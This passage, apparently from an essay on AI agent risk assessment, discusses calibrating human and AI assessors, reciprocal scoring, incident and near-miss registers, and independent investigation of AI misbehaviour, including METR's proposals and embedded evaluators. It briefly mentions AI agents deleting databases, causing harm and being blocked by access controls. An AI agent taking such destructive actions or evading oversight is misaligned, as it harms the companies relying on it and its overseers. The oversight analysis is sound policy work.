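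There is stronger evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by chance. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 5%, so a company has good reason to test its assessors before relying on their numbers.

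Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage honest answers to each question, and they may not. In the example with ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain every answer, with five on each side of the median, gets a calibration score of 0.55. The expert can raise the score to 0.68 by deliberately missing one answer, because accurate 90% ranges should miss about one in ten.

The freight company could start by weighting its assessors equally and excluding only those with very poor calibration. It would lose little by waiting for more data before trying to distinguish A from B.

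### Calibration questions for agent risk

The best calibration questions closely resemble the questions the company wants answered. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) prefer questions about the same subject whose answers will become known soon after the experts respond. They consider past data from the same subject or future data from a neighbouring one reasonable, and past data from a neighbouring subject a last resort.

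The freight company could ask assessors to predict in how many of its agents' next 100,000 tasks the access controls will block an action. It could also use unpublished logs to ask about the agents' past, for example how many refunds staff reversed last quarter. For a neighbouring subject, assessors could predict how often a newly released model will cause harm in rebuilt incidents like those of Wang and colleagues. Published results from those replications would be the last resort, because an assessor may already have read them.

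AI assessors can take part too, because Cooke's method treats people and computer programs the same way. The company should ask them only about future events or records it has never published, since their training data may contain the answers to other questions.

Hanea and Nane recommend asking calibration questions in exactly the same format as the questions that matter. They cite two studies in which experts who estimated single quantities well tended to do worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. An assessor who can predict how many actions the controls will block may therefore be poor at judging whether one fault would disable both the alarm and the backups. The company should include calibration questions about such combinations and can find the answers by disabling alarms in a copy of the system.

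Percentiles also work poorly for small probabilities and small counts. Experts asked for a very low percentage often give 0% as their 5th percentile, which leaves no room for a lower value. Asking for the number of events per million tasks may help. When the expected number of events is about one, an assessor can't choose a value between zero and one. The company should use calibration questions with larger counts, and ask for a plain probability when the event is rare.

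Even good calibration questions mostly concern events that happen often enough to tally, so they are a weak test of skill at predicting disasters. The company can reduce this weakness by taking some questions from simulations of severe failures.

Finding good questions takes time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report that experts in a study of ice sheets spent more time agreeing on the best set of questions than generating them. The work also requires an analyst who is comfortable with statistics, so an insurer or industry body could prepare one set of questions for many companies.

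### Reciprocal scoring

Some claims can never be checked, such as a forecast of what would have happened if the company had ignored a warning. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to score such forecasts. They divide forecasters with good track records into two separate groups, ask each one to predict the median forecast of the other group, and give larger prizes for closer predictions.

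If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Karger and colleagues tested this with ten questions whose answers became known within weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of highly accurate forecasters, and the third only by lottery.

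On the main measure, people rewarded for accuracy and people rewarded for matching the panel did not differ significantly, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used five percentiles instead of the median alone, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better. These results are good evidence that rewarding people for matching the panel can motivate careful forecasts when they can look up useful information and the panel is skilled. The experiment didn't test what happens when the whole panel shares a mistake.

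In that case, reciprocal scoring rewards the mistake. Suppose T is a forecaster's own estimate of the truth and M is the median they expect from the other group. If they care about the truth with strength α and about the prize with strength π, they choose the forecast f that minimises:

α(f − T)² + π(f − M)²

Setting the slope to zero gives:

f = (αT + πM) / (α + π)

Suppose an assessor believes the chance of data loss is 5% but expects the other group to say 1%. If the prize matters nine times as much to the assessor as the truth, the assessor's best answer is (5 + 9 × 1)/10, or 1.4%. If the real risk is 5%, the method has led an assessor who was right to report a falsely reassuring number.

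Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical model by assuming that every forecaster's information is unbiased and independent. An assessor then expects the other group to reach the same estimate on average, so M equals T. That assumption fails when five consultants all work from the same outdated diagram.

Private information creates a similar incentive. If only one assessor knows that a credential opens the backups, and the other group won't find out, that assessor will score better by ignoring the fact. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But if the fact is missing from the documents everyone received, the chances are no longer independent, and a larger team may not help.

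Forecasters can also win without doing any research. If three people get a prize only when their answers match, they can all answer zero. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, and keeping the groups from communicating.

The freight company should use reciprocal scores only for claims that it can never check, and publish them separately from scores based on events. It should also ask assessors to record their private estimates, with no prize for matching the other group. A large difference between an assessor's two numbers could reveal a useful dissenting opinion.

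### What the record needs from outside

One company's 40 deployment-years are too few to establish the risk of rare losses. An insurer with 100 similar clients would collect 4,000 deployment-years of data a year, enough to bring the upper bound on that risk below 0.1% if no loss occurred, every client reported honestly, and the agents failed independently. The insurer would have to know which models its clients use to judge whether failures are independent.

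Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses would provide the number of failures, and exposure data would allow that number to be turned into a rate. Public catalogues can't replace either. In the Agent Incident Registry, 54% of the records of actions by fully autonomous generative AI systems involved harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Different kinds of system entered the registry by different routes, so this gap doesn't show that autonomy is dangerous. Kumar and colleagues also point out that nobody can work out from duplicate reports how many events never became public.

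A law or insurance contract could require companies to report each incident and near miss, along with the number of tasks, the agent's permissions and the model version. It would need to define a near miss narrowly enough that companies could comply. For example, the definition could cover any action that did damage before staff reversed it, and any blocked action that would have done damage according to a replay.

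Companies may resist disclosure because, after an accident, a customer could use the hazard list to argue that the company knew about the danger. Published details could also help attackers. If companies respond by writing vaguer assessments, the register will be much less useful. A regulator could receive the full records in confidence and publish only totals and repaired faults. Lawmakers could also stop courts from using near-miss reports against the companies that filed them, while leaving companies liable for actual harm.

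Companies also need to preserve the evidence. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a database needs the agent's complete logs and instructions, a copy of the system as it was at the time, and the original model. If the freight company rents the model from a developer, it can't keep a copy itself, so its contract should require the developer to keep that version available for a fixed period after an incident.

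After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log serious misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also examine whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower early report to establish the basic facts.

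Independent investigations would also make scoring fairer. If an assessor predicted that a broad credential would lead to data loss, and a loss occurs, the company should wait for the investigators' report before scoring the claim about the cause.

Current rules and commitments supply only part of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a payment that the freight company recalls in time wouldn't qualify. The reporting duty also doesn't produce a count of each deployed agent's tasks. Illinois's audit requirement begins only in 2028, too late for a register's first year. Those audits would contribute most to a track record if auditors compared earlier assessments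 with later events and published where the assessments were wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including to training and staff. That could provide much of the access METR asked for. But the commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

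Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would reduce this conflict of interest.

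Embedded evaluators could start a track record at these two developers by registering a few predictions before each model's release and publishing the results a year later. They would still see little of what happens at the freight company, because the company, as the customer, controls its own permissions, backups and monitoring. Its insurer is better placed to collect records of what happens there, because it can make reporting a condition of cover.
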